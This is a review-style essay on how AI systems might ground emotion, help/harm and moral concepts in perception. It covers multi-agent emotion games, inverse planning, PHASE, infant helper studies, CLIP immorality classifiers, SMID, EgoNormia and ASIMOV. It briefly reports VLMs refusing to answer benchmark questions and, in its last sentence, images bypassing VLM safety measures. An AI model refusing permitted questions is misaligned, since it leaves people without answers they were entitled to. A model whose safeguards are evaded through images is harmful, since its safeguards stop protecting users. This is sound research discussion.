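
Here X is the current value, μ the emotion's point, θ the speed at which X returns to it, and σ the size of the random disturbances dW. Every clip appeared in seven versions, each starting from the point of a different emotion, as though the agent had just been feeling something else.

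A neural network in each agent compressed the face, voice and body into a code of nine numbers. A second component sorted these codes into nine clusters, one for each available word. The agents then played the Metropolis-Hastings game, using integers as words, and adjusted their clusters to fit the outcome. Zhang and colleagues compared these agents with agents that never accepted a word (r = 0) and with agents that always did (r = 1).

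They also varied agent B's body. In one condition, they moved its happy point to a valence of −0.9 and an arousal of −0.5, so that happy events produced an unpleasant, sluggish state. In two others, they cut the settings for one dimension to a quarter, valence in one and arousal in the other, which left B with a weak signal on that dimension.

The table gives averages over ten runs. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if the agents always use the same word and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. Match is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if an agent groups the clips exactly as the emotion labels do and about 0 if it groups them at random. The index doesn't depend on which words the agent uses for the groups.

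| Agent B's body | Agreement: never accept | Agreement: game | Agreement: always accept | Match (A / B): never accept | Match (A / B): game | Match (A / B): always accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.28 / 0.21 | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Happy reversed | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.09 / 0.08 |
| Weak valence | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
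| Weak arousal | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| No bodily signal in either agent | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.15 |

Reversing agent B's happy state hardly reduced agreement, and weakening a dimension reduced it only moderately. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can share emotion categories without having the same bodily reactions. Communication barely changed the similarity between the two agents' internal codes. When their bodies were the same, the similarity was 0.18 without communication and 0.22 with it. This makes sense because each exchange conveys only one of nine words, while each clip contains about 25,000 numbers.

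How an agent sorted the clips depended partly on its partner. When B had weak arousal, it correctly grouped 31% of angry clips on its own and 53% after playing the game. Agent A correctly grouped 72% of neutral clips when B's body matched its own, but only 53% when B had weak arousal.

The near-zero scores for agents that never accept a word are less informative than they look, because each agent numbers its clusters arbitrarily. Two agents with identical categories could score zero if one labels a cluster 3 and the other labels it 5. Taniguchi and colleagues make this point about the agents that don't communicate in their own 2026 experiments. The agents that always accept a word are a better comparison, and they did badly on both measures when they had a bodily signal. Being able to reject a word seems to protect an agent from its partner's mistakes.

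### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Agreement still doesn't show that the words refer to emotions. If both agents had sorted the events by how loud their voices were, and their voices always rose and fell together, they would agree perfectly on words that referred to volume rather than anger.

The results include milder cases of the same thing. Agents without a bodily signal agreed about as well as those in which B had weak valence (0.38 and 0.39), but their categories matched the emotion labels less well. An earlier test with handwritten digits is a clearer case. Agents that always accepted learned to use the same words for the same muddled categories. Their agreement reached 0.81, but Taniguchi and colleagues found that they sorted the digits no better than agents that had never communicated.

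The best match in the emotion study was only 0.43. Agent A correctly grouped just 41% of the clips showing disgust when the two bodies were the same. Some of the shared words probably don't correspond to any single human emotion.

The match scores may also overstate what the agents achieved. The agents never received the emotion labels, as Zhang and colleagues stress, but the label determined where the bodily signal settled, so anyone who knew the eight points could often have inferred the emotion from the signal. The labels probably entered through the pairing as well, since the two clips in a pair represented reactions to one event and so presumably showed the same emotion. The experimenters had thus built eight categories into the agents' world from the start, which fits poorly with a theory in which an emotion has no fixed bodily pattern.

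It also weakens the case that bodily sensation matters. Zhang and colleagues report that adding any bodily signal raised scores substantially over face and voice alone, but an artificial signal centred on the right answer ought to help. Even so, when B had weak arousal, agreement rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and B's match stayed at 0.20.

### Are emotions a matter of agreement?

A constructionist could reply that there is nothing for the agents to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat the labels as a reference for comparison, not as correct answers, because the labels record only what the actors were asked to portray. In a related simulation study, *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model*, Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii (2026) go further and compare emotion concepts to money, which exists only because people agree that it does.

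In the simulation, two agents regulate their energy and body temperature with actions such as eating, sleeping and warming up. One initially prefers to be warm and the other prefers to be cool. They exchange words that stand for actions, and when one agent rejects a word, the agent that proposed it shifts its preferences towards the outcome it expects from its partner's word. Over time both come to prefer a temperature in between, and some words that meant "eat" come to mean "sleep". Part of this agreement arises because the update rule changes the agents' preferences, not because either agent learns anything about the other's body.

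The comparison with money supports less than it seems to. Two people can agree to use pebbles as currency between themselves, but no shop has to accept them. Likewise, a word that two agents share may be a genuine concept for the pair without being the human concept "anger". To acquire the human concept, they would need to agree on the word's use with people too. Agreement also can't settle everything. If two agents agree that a trembling dog is calm, their agreement doesn't change what the dog feels, whether or not anyone can perceive it.

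In the pair with the reversed happy state, the agents largely agreed on their words even though happy events put one body into a pleasant state and the other into an unpleasant one. Zhang and colleagues see this as ordinary, since two people can agree that someone is angry without having the same visceral reaction. The difference in bodily states matters more if the word is supposed to guide how an agent treats others. Neither state had any consequences in this study, because the agents had nothing to seek or avoid and only sorted the bodily signal along with their other inputs.

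Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that actors' performances differ from spontaneous emotion, that two agents cannot represent a culture, and that people convey feelings with much more than a single word. They plan to replace the simulated bodily states with measurements such as heart-rate variability. That would be a much stronger test, because the experimenters could no longer decide in advance which bodily states go with each emotion.

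## Recognising help and harm in moving shapes

People can often see one person help or obstruct another, although they cannot sense another person's racing heart. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short animated film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle. The shapes have no faces and say nothing, yet people describe them as chasing, hiding from and protecting one another. People can therefore apply at least some social concepts based on motion alone.

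The film doesn't show how viewers do this. Helping has no typical pattern of movement, though chasing may. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who picks up an object next to another person and carries it in the direction that person is walking. This is probably help, but it could be theft. A helper might instead clear an obstacle or step aside. These acts look different but share a purpose, which the observer has to infer.

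### From an action back to a goal

Inverse planning is one account of how observers make this inference. Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do, as when someone who wants coffee walks to the kitchen. An observer can reverse this by assuming that an agent acts fairly efficiently towards its goal and asking which goal would make its action likely. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

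Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended the method to goals that concern another agent. In their model, an agent with such a goal receives

reward = w × (the other agent's expected reward) − cost of acting

Helping means giving positive weight to another agent's reward (w > 0), and hindering means giving it negative weight (w < 0). The size of w determines how much of its own reward the agent will give up to help or hinder. Because the definition doesn't depend on any particular movement, it also covers ways of helping that the observer has never seen.

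In an invented example, a small agent wants to reach a flower, but a boulder blocks its path. A large agent pushes the boulder aside, which raises the small agent's expected reward by 2 and lowers the large agent's own reward by 1. The observer initially considers three possibilities equally likely: the large agent is helping (w = 1), indifferent (w = 0) or hindering (w = −1). Pushing has a value of 2w − 1, and leaving the boulder alone has a value of 0. If agents usually but not always choose the better option, the probability of pushing is e^value / (e^value + 1).

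| Possible goal | Value of pushing | Probability of pushing, given the goal | Probability of the goal, after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Indifferent | −1 | 0.27 | 26% |
| Hinder | −3 | 0.05 | 5% |

The last column divides each probability of pushing by the sum of all three. A second helpful act with the same costs and benefits would raise the probability of helping to 88%. But if the boulder also blocked the large agent's own path to a tree, and reaching the tree was worth 2 to it, an indifferent agent would be as likely to push as a helper would be. The probability of helping after a single push would then be only 48%. The same movement can therefore be good or poor evidence of help, depending on what else the agent might want.

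Ullman and colleagues tested their model on 20 adults, who watched a large and a small agent move through a maze in 24 scenarios. The researchers stopped each scenario at four points and asked whether the large agent wanted to reach a flower, reach a tree, help the small agent or hinder it. They also built a comparison model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, and fitted it to the participants' answers.

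The cue model predicted judgements about the flower and the tree slightly better than inverse planning did. However, it was poor at telling helping from hindering, where its correlation with human judgements was 0.44, compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. It also transferred badly. When fitted to scenarios without a boulder, its correlation with people's judgements of scenarios with one was only 0.42.

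The inverse planning model's formula describes useful help better than kindness, and its results sometimes differed from people's judgments. In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one a step closer to a nearby flower and then went off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of help, but it counted for less in the model because the small agent could easily have reached the flower by itself. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with goals they expect won't be achieved. Someone may spend an hour searching a beach for a stranger's ring with little hope of finding it.

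The formula also defines hindering rather than harm. It depends on whether someone gets what they are trying to get, which may not be good for them. A woman who takes the car keys from her drunk friend is hindering him, and a lookout at a burglary is helping the burglar. Some harms, such as spreading a rumour the victim never hears about, may not visibly block any goal.

### Five hundred small dramas

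Netanyahu and colleagues turned this approach into a test for machines. Their dataset, PHASE, contains 500 animations, each 10 to 25 seconds long, in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Two trapezoids with a limited field of view move among walls, circles and four coloured landmarks. Each trapezoid either has its own goal, such as taking the blue circle to a landmark, or aims to help or hinder the other. The designers set the social weight to 1, 0 or −1. A planning program chose each agent's actions, and a physics engine calculated what happened. In one video, a weak agent struggles to move a circle until a stronger one comes to help.

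People readily saw social events in these videos. Netanyahu and colleagues asked 130 participants to label 100 of the videos using a list of 23 types of interaction. For 18 of the types, at least one video received that label from half or more of its viewers.

The main task for machines was to identify each agent's goal and classify the agents' relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Netanyahu and colleagues built an inverse planning program called SIMPLE, which starts with 15 guesses about the agents' goals, social weights and strengths. It simulates the scene under each guess and compares the result with the video. It then makes a new guess based on a stretch of the video that the simulation got wrong. To choose between the new guess and the old one, SIMPLE uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which the agents in the emotion study used to accept or reject words.

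| Judge | Correct goals | Correct relationships |
|---|---|---|
| People (most common answer) | 97% | 99% |
| SIMPLE | 87% | 88% |
| Graph neural network | 48.5% | 61% |
| Recurrent neural network | 40.5% | 77% |

SIMPLE had a large advantage over the two networks. It ran its simulations with the same planner and physics engine that had produced the videos, so a simulation based on a correct guess should have closely matched the video. The networks had to learn from 320 training videos. The scores show that a program with a built-in model of how the agents plan can recover their goals from motion. Agents that planned differently would be a harder test.

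### Simulating minds or seeing relations

Inverse planning is slow, but people recognise social interactions very quickly. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, propose that much of this recognition is visual. Their network, SocialGNN, represents each video frame as a graph in which each agent or object is a node with a position, speed, angle and size, and lines connect nodes that are touching. It combines the graphs over time and classifies the relationship between the agents without simulating anything or inferring goals.

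Malik and Isik trained SocialGNN on people's ratings of the PHASE videos instead of the simulator's labels because the two often differed. In 296 of the 500 videos, the label based on the agents' social goals was neutral, but for 200 of these the most common human rating was friendly or adversarial. One reason is that two agents may both want the blue circle at the green landmark. They look like partners even though neither gives any weight to the other's reward, so the formal definition of helping doesn't cover everything people see as cooperation.

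On 400 standard videos, SocialGNN matched human ratings better than SIMPLE did. A similar network without the graph structure did worse, even when it received the same information about which shapes were touching. SIMPLE did better on the other 100 videos, which had new layouts and new combinations of goals, but it used thousands of times as much computing power. On these new videos, each model explained part of the variation in human ratings that the other did not. Malik and Isik conclude that people probably combine visual recognition with reasoning about minds.

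*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) favours inverse planning when the task includes identifying goals. Ying and colleagues collected new judgements from 200 people, who correctly identified 78% of goals and 89% of relationships. These figures are lower than in 2021 because they average individual participants' scores instead of scoring the most common answer. The inverse planning model, SIMPLE, had the highest overall accuracy of the models on both tasks. The correlation between its probabilities and the spread of human answers was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while every other model's correlations were below 0.6.

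The clearest difference came in scenes where two agents wanted to take the same circle to different places. Agents in a tug-of-war stay attached to the circle and move together, much like agents carrying it. SocialGNN, which Ying and colleagues had extended to identify goals, misclassified the relationship in every one of these scenes. SIMPLE classified 91% of the relationships correctly but identified only 59% of the goals, while people identified 76%. It often mistook competition for deliberate obstruction. This mistake matters for moral concepts because it is like treating a person who wants the last seat on a train as a bully who just wants to keep somebody else standing.

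The study had few competing scenes, and the confidence interval for SIMPLE's 59% ran from 41% to 77%. The new version of SocialGNN also had a harder task than the original, which only had to choose among three relationships. The study still suggests that contact and correlated movement aren't enough to tell what friends or enemies are trying to do, but it doesn't refute Malik and Isik's claim that people can tell friends from enemies visually.

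### Videos of people

Ying and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model (VLM), which is a neural network trained on images or video together with text. They gave it the rules of the animations and the full list of possible goals. Its judgements still matched human ones much less closely than SIMPLE's did, and it was particularly poor at competing scenes. This was a 2025 model, so later ones may do better.

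Real footage contains faces, clothes and settings as well as motion. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 image, video and language models on 250 three-second clips of everyday social actions. Participants had rated how far apart the people in each clip were, whether they were facing each other, acting jointly or communicating, and how pleasant and intense the scene was. The researchers tried to predict these ratings from each model's internal representations, fitting the predictions on 200 clips and testing them on the other 50.

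Image models best predicted spatial features such as distance. For every social and action rating, the best model was a language model, although the language models received captions instead of video. The researchers had asked people to write captions describing the "actions and interactions" in each clip. A caption such as "a man helps a child onto a swing" would already contain the social judgement. The result is therefore better evidence of what the vision models lacked than of social perception in the language models.

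Part of what they lacked may be basic information about body pose. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) reports that vision models match human social judgements to the degree that they encode three-dimensional body poses. A network trained to recognise objects can identify two people without representing which way each is facing.

*GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they refer to as GPT-4V, to rate 138 social features in 468 film stills and 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood. The features included personality traits, bodily states and qualities of the interaction. They compared the model's ratings with those of 2,254 people and concluded that it rated individual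 features at a human-like level.

The researchers judged the model against how well one person's ratings track the average of other people's. This benchmark is demanding for a concrete feature such as a person's sex, but less so for moral righteousness, on which people disagree more. The researchers also averaged the model's ratings over five runs, which improved its agreement with people.

The model could not process video directly, so it received eight frames from each clip and a transcript of the dialogue. This removed most of the motion but kept the other cues, unlike Heider and Simmel's film, which contained little except motion. A still of a woman crying while a man holds her hand, with the line "I'm so sorry", leaves little to infer from movement. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the same films. The good result with films is compatible with the poor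 one with shapes, because a VLM may have learned which social words people use for scenes that look and sound a certain way, but still fail to infer an unfamiliar shape's purpose from its path.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

If infants recognise help before they can speak, the concept can't depend on captions or dialogue. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the best-known evidence, a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants aged 6 and 10 months watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. In some scenes a helper bumped the climber up the hill, and in others a hinderer bumped it down. When infants could reach for one of the two, they tended to choose the helper. They also chose the helper over a neutral character, and a neutral character over the hinderer, which suggested that they liked helpers and also disliked hinderers.

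*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offered the simpler explanation that infants might prefer whichever character they associate with bouncing, since the climber bounced after reaching the top. Hamlin replied with experiments that set bouncing against a social cue, and reported that infants' preference for the helper depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the basic preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. In a related 2011 study, a puppet tried to open a box, and 75% of 9-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice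 to replicate this result. A large study by ManyBabies, a collaboration of laboratories that study infants, did not find the preference either.

Some evidence still supports a preference for helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that 11-month-olds looked more at a character that had helped another recover a ball. It suggests two reasons why this study found an effect when others didn't. The effect may be larger with the ball than with the hill or the box, and looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. Even so, the claim that babies prefer helpers is far less secure than it seemed in 2007, and theories that rely on it need more caution. For example, *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) combined experiments on 10-month-olds with a Bayesian model to argue that infants evaluate others by inferring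 their mental states.

Infants may be able to recognise help even though the replications failed. To reach for the helper, an infant must distinguish helping from hindering, prefer the helper and act on that preference. An infant who understood the scene but had no preference would choose at random. Measuring how long infants look has a different weakness, since people also look longer at things they find strange.

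### Recognition without concern

Inverse planning lets a program recognise help without valuing it. The inference about the boulder includes the weight that the large agent gives to the small agent's reward, but not the observer's own preferences. An observer that wanted the small agent to fail would calculate the same 70%. It might find the result useful, because obstructing people effectively requires knowing what they are trying to do. In PHASE, changing the weight from 1 to −1 turns a helper into a hinderer with the same knowledge. A program that classified every video correctly would have good referential grounding for "help" but no affective grounding.

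Even the referential grounding relies heavily on the designers, because SIMPLE chooses agents' goals from a fixed list. Ullman and colleagues' model had four goals, and the latest version of the PHASE task has 36, such as "get blue item to red landmark". If a trapezoid were dancing, SIMPLE would assign it whichever listed goals best fitted its path. Some recent methods use language models to suggest goals instead. Ying and colleagues note that these methods work with symbolic descriptions of actions, and that it is unclear whether they can handle continuous motion.

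The programs also start with a concept of an agent. SIMPLE assigns goals to the trapezoids and never to the circles, SocialGNN's input marks each shape as an agent or an object, and Gemini's instructions described the trapezoids as "creatures". The shapes that Heider and Simmel showed their viewers were not marked as agents or objects.

A machine may be able to learn part of this concept. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) compares two similar networks. One learned to recognise animate things before learning to predict their behaviour, and the other learned both together. The first network predicted behaviour more accurately and needed less data, but its designers chose which concept it learned first.

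Inverse planning fails Taddeo and Floridi's standard because its designers wrote the meaning of "help" into a formula. But the formula, like Harnad's definition of a zebra, builds a new concept out of simpler ones. The weak point is the concept of reward. In PHASE, an agent's reward depends mostly on where the shapes end up, so its movements reveal a good deal about what it wants. Real creatures' movements don't always reveal their interests. A fish that swims away from a net shows what it is trying to avoid, but once it is thrashing on the deck, its movements are no longer an efficient plan for reaching anything.

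## Judging right and wrong from pictures and video

The programs that recognised helping needed movement as input. A photograph has no movement, but most people who see one of a soldier hugging a child will say that it shows something good. Several research groups have tried to get machines to make moral judgements from images in the same way, without working out anyone's goals.

### From a sentence to a picture

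Researchers have large collections of sentences that people have marked as describing right or wrong conduct, but few such collections of pictures. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, got around this with CLIP, a VLM that represents pictures and sentences in the same form. CLIP has two networks, called encoders. One turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million pictures with captions. During training, the encoders adjust until each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's and away from those of other captions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

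similarity = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|)

where v is the picture's vector and t the sentence's. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Jeong and colleagues trained a small classifier on sentence vectors alone, without changing the encoders. The sentences came from the ETHICS dataset, where people had labelled more than 13,000 everyday scenarios as immoral or not. They then applied the classifier to picture vectors.

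An invented example with two numbers per vector, instead of the usual 512 or more, shows the steps. Suppose the text encoder turns "I punched my friend" into (0.96, 0.28) and "I hugged my friend" into (0.28, 0.96). People have labelled the punch immoral and the hug acceptable, so the classifier learns a rule such as

P(immoral) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(x − y)))

where x and y are the two numbers. This gives 97% for the punch and 3% for the hug. Next, the image encoder turns a photograph of one man hitting another into (0.80, 0.60). The photograph's similarity is 0.94 to the sentence about the punch and 0.80 to the one about the hug. The classifier treats the photograph's numbers exactly as it would treat a sentence's and returns 73%, although nobody has ever given it a labelled picture.

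The classifier learns "immoral" from descriptions, much as someone in Harnad's example who can already recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "striped horse". CLIP has already connected the words in the classifier's descriptions to pictures, but it learned those connections from captions, which mostly mention what is visible. This may be why the classifiers built on CLIP judged only 74% to 79% of new ETHICS sentences correctly, while the best network trained only on language reached 90%.

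Jeong and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,172 pictures found by searching for 25 kinds of wrongdoing. The average immorality score was 0.90 for armed robbery, 0.86 for slapping, 0.78 for cheating in exams and 0.55 for space junk. The classifier also classified a picture of a hammer as acceptable but one of a person striking with a hammer as immoral. The results were less convincing when the classifier selected the pictures. They used it to find immoral pictures in ImageNet, a large general collection, and asked 172 people to rate a sample of these and other pictures for immorality on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4.10 for pictures from the searches and 1.91 for everyday photographs. For the pictures the classifier had selected, it was 3.14, close to the middle of the scale, even though the classifier had given each of them a score of at least 0.9.

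### How people rate moral photographs

The largest set of human ratings for such work is the *Socio-Moral Image Database*, or SMID (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked 476 people to find pictures representing concepts such as "theft", "cruelty" and "teamwork". The researchers kept 2,941 photographs, which 1,812 American crowdworkers and 904 Australian psychology students rated. One scale ran from 1 for "immoral/blameworthy" to 5 for "moral/praiseworthy". On five others, raters scored how strongly the photograph brought to mind care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, the main moral concerns in Moral Foundations Theory. Each photograph received about 35 ratings on each scale.

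Individual raters did not agree closely. Crone and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in single ratings came from the photographs rather than from the raters or chance. For morality, the share was between 40% and 60%, which researchers conventionally call "fair" agreement. For each of the five concerns it was below 40%, and it was lowest for fairness. Averages over all the raters were much more reliable because individual quirks tend to cancel out. But an average can hide disagreement. If half the raters give a photograph of a protest a 1 and the other half give it a 5, its average is 3, the same as for a photograph of a cloud that everyone rates 3.

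For SMID, people searched for photographs that represented a moral concept, and Crone and colleagues removed any that showed famous people or contained text that viewers had to read. Both steps favour wrongs that are easy to see, such as a raised fist, over wrongs like a forged signature. SMID is therefore a fairly generous test of whether a moral concept can be tied to what a camera records.

Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, used SMID to compare pictures with words. They captioned every photograph with an automatic Microsoft service and turned both the captions and the photographs into vectors. They then fitted a linear formula to 80% of the photographs and used it to predict the average human ratings of the rest. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the overall average.

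| Information used | Morality | Care | Fairness | Average of all six scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the caption, ignoring order | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| CLIP vector of the caption | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| CLIP vector of the photograph in greyscale | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| CLIP vector of the photograph in colour | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Caption and colour photograph together | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

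Zhu and colleagues conclude that text alone cannot capture people's moral judgements of images, but their results support a narrower claim, that short automatic captions leave out a lot. The caption "a man hugging a child" omits the uniform, the ruins behind them and the look on the child's face, but a careful writer could have included all three. In Garcia and colleagues' study, captions written by people were informative enough for language models to outperform vision models.

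It is also unclear how much of the 0.67 reflects morality. Removing the colour from the photographs lowered every score slightly, though it doesn't change what anyone in them is doing. The same method could predict how pleasant people found the photographs, and a formula that only separated pleasant scenes from unpleasant ones would probably do quite well on morality too.

Zhu and colleagues then applied their formula to *New York Times* photographs from 2010 to 2018. Pictures from the United States scored higher on morality than those from Africa or the Middle East, many of which showed war and its aftermath. One caption reads "Children receiving treatment after the gas attack". The children and the medical staff have done nothing wrong, and whoever released the gas isn't in the picture. A low score for such a photograph would indicate that it relates to wrongdoing, but not who did what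 to whom.

### What should the camera wearer do?

A robot or an assistant in smart glasses has to choose what to do, which rating photographs doesn't test. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos that people recorded with wearable cameras. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in mud. Stepping straight in to help could leave both hikers stuck, and walking off would be unkind, so the right answer is to reach dry ground before helping. For each question, a model has to pick the best of five actions, pick the best justification for it and mark all the sensible actions.

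Rezaei and colleagues used a VLM to write most of the options. For each clip, it generated a correct action and changed details of the situation to produce three alternatives, each of which would have been reasonable in slightly different circumstances. The fifth option was "None". Language models then filtered out implausible options and questions that a model could answer without the video. Two people checked each remaining question, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

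People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time with the video and 22.1% without it. A model that always chose the same option could score 25.3%. When models received a detailed written description instead of the video, the best score was 41.5%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. The gap between people and the best model with video was smaller for marking sensible actions, where people scored 85.1% and the model scored 62.8%.

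Rezaei and colleagues built the test in a way that widened some of these gaps. They removed questions that models could answer without the video, so scores without it were bound to be low. They also kept only questions whose answer their checkers or they could settle on, so 92.4% overstates how often people agree about what to do in everyday life. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

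Rezaei and colleagues examined models' written reasoning on 100 questions and sorted the mistakes into four types: misjudging which actions were sensible, putting the wrong norm first when two conflicted, misperceiving the scene, and refusing to answer. Over 70% of the errors concerned norms and fewer than 25% concerned perception. If this is right, better perception would fix only a minority of the mistakes. Putting the wrong norm first accounted for a larger share of errors in better models, and a still larger share among people.

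The two kinds of error are not always easy to tell apart. In one case, o3-mini, working from a written description, thought women doing housework were enjoying some entertainment, so it missed that they needed help. That could count as misreading the scene or as not knowing when to offer help. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Rules from injury reports

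Physical harm is the most urgent moral concept for robots. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) present the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They used text and image generators to turn images of real scenes and hospital reports of human injuries into situations that a robot should avoid. They also developed a way to use real-world data to automatically generate "robot constitutions", which are lists of written rules meant to steer what a robot does.

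Suppose a hospital report describes a toddler who pulled a cup of tea off a table and scalded her arm. An image generator could produce a picture of a kitchen with a toddler beside a table, and the test could ask whether a robot should set a hot drink down there. A language model could derive the rule "Keep hot liquids out of children's reach" from the same report. Researchers could then check whether the robot's answers were closer to people's with the rule than without it.

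A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, concentrates on common-sense physical safety. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the examples of knowing that a box may be too heavy to lift and that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. In one part of the test, models must point to places in an image while obeying safety instructions for a particular robot's body. Another part uses photorealistic videos of situations that could lead to injury. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 287 of these videos.

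Injury reports are a different kind of teaching signal from the ratings in SMID because they record what happened to someone, so nobody has to rate whether a scald was harmful. They also connect a harmless-looking scene, such as a cup near the edge of a table, to a later injury that a picture of the scene could not show. But hospitals only report injuries that people seek treatment for, so a robot that learned about harm from these reports would learn about burns and falls but not about humiliating someone or reading their diary.

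A robot may also struggle to tell when a rule applies, even if the rule is easy to write. It can usually see whether a child is near the tea, but it can rarely see who owns something or whether the owner has given permission, which it needs to know to follow the rule "Don't take things without the owner's permission."

### Ten seconds of video

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a still picture gives limited information for a moral judgement, and they tried to choose wrongs that are intuitively obvious. But one of their 25 search terms was "affair", for which the classifier's average score was 0.77. A picture of an affair presumably shows two people kissing or holding hands, but not that they are married to other people.

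Consider a ten-second video, invented for this purpose, in which a woman wheels a bicycle out of a shed and rides away.

| What the video doesn't show | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|
| The bicycle is hers | No |
| It belongs to her neighbour, who told her to use it whenever she likes | No |
| It belongs to her neighbour, who has no idea that she is taking it | Yes, because he hasn't consented |
| It was hers, but she sold it this morning to a man who is on his way to collect it | Yes, because she no longer owns it |
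| It is hers, but she promised to lend it to her brother this afternoon for a job interview | Yes, because she is breaking a promise |

The pixels are the same in every row, so the encoder produces the same vector v and the classifier returns the same score. The classifier must therefore be wrong about some of the rows. If nine out of ten such videos are innocent, a program that has only the video does best by calling them all innocent, and it will still be wrong one time in ten, even with a sharper camera or a larger network.

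The recent paper *Moral dynamics* proposes that people infer something about the action they observed before making a moral judgement, rather than judging directly from visual features. Inverse planning is one way to make that inference. But in this example, even a perfect inference about the woman's immediate goal would not be enough, since she means to ride the bicycle away in every row. The observer also needs to know who owns the bicycle and what she has agreed with other people.

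A video that started earlier might have shown the neighbour nodding towards the shed, and a robot that lived with the family might have heard the promise to the brother. The limit therefore applies to judging from a single clip, not to everything an agent could perceive. But hearing the promise would help only if the robot already understood what a promise was.

Another remedy is to give the program the missing facts in words, but the effect of those words has to depend on the picture. "She has the owner's permission" should completely change the verdict on the woman with the bicycle but make no difference to the verdict on a woman kicking her own dog. Zhu and colleagues added the caption's vector to the photograph's, which was reasonable for their purpose. If a linear formula computes the score from that sum, however, a given caption shifts the score by the same amount whatever the photograph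 shows, apart from a rescaling.

### Whose judgement, and whose word?

When an image or video doesn't show whether an act is right or wrong, its label depends on who judges it. SMID's labels come from American crowdworkers and students in Melbourne, and all of EgoNormia's annotators were in the United States. Rezaei and colleagues say their test records norms rather than prescribing them, and warn that norms vary between cultures. A broader panel would make the labels more representative, but its members would still be judging strangers only from what they can see. In the bicycle example, asking the neighbour would be more informative than averaging the opinions of a thousand viewers.

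One reply is that people depend on others' judgements too. Children learn that stealing is wrong partly because adults tell them so, and most people who condemn embezzlement have never seen anyone embezzle. People watching the bicycle video would also need someone to tell them who owned the bicycle. It would be unfair to demand that a machine learn moral concepts from perception alone when no human does.

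This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that relying on testimony disqualifies a machine. But testimony can supply verdicts, such as "that was wrong", or facts, such as "that's my bicycle", and the classifier of Jeong and colleagues learned only from verdicts. Verdicts on similar cases help. When Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o five similar examples from EgoNormia, its score on new questions rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%. A model can learn from such examples what people usually think of borrowing without asking, but not whether this particular woman asked.

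Testimony can also mislead. *Predictive cues elicit a liminal confirmation bias in the moral evaluation* reports that when 30 people at a Japanese university saw a cue before judging SMID photographs, the cue biased their judgements towards what they had been led to expect. According to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), adding images changes the moral decisions of leading VLMs and can bypass safety measures designed for text. A model that has read all the relevant facts may still give too much weight to how the scene looks.

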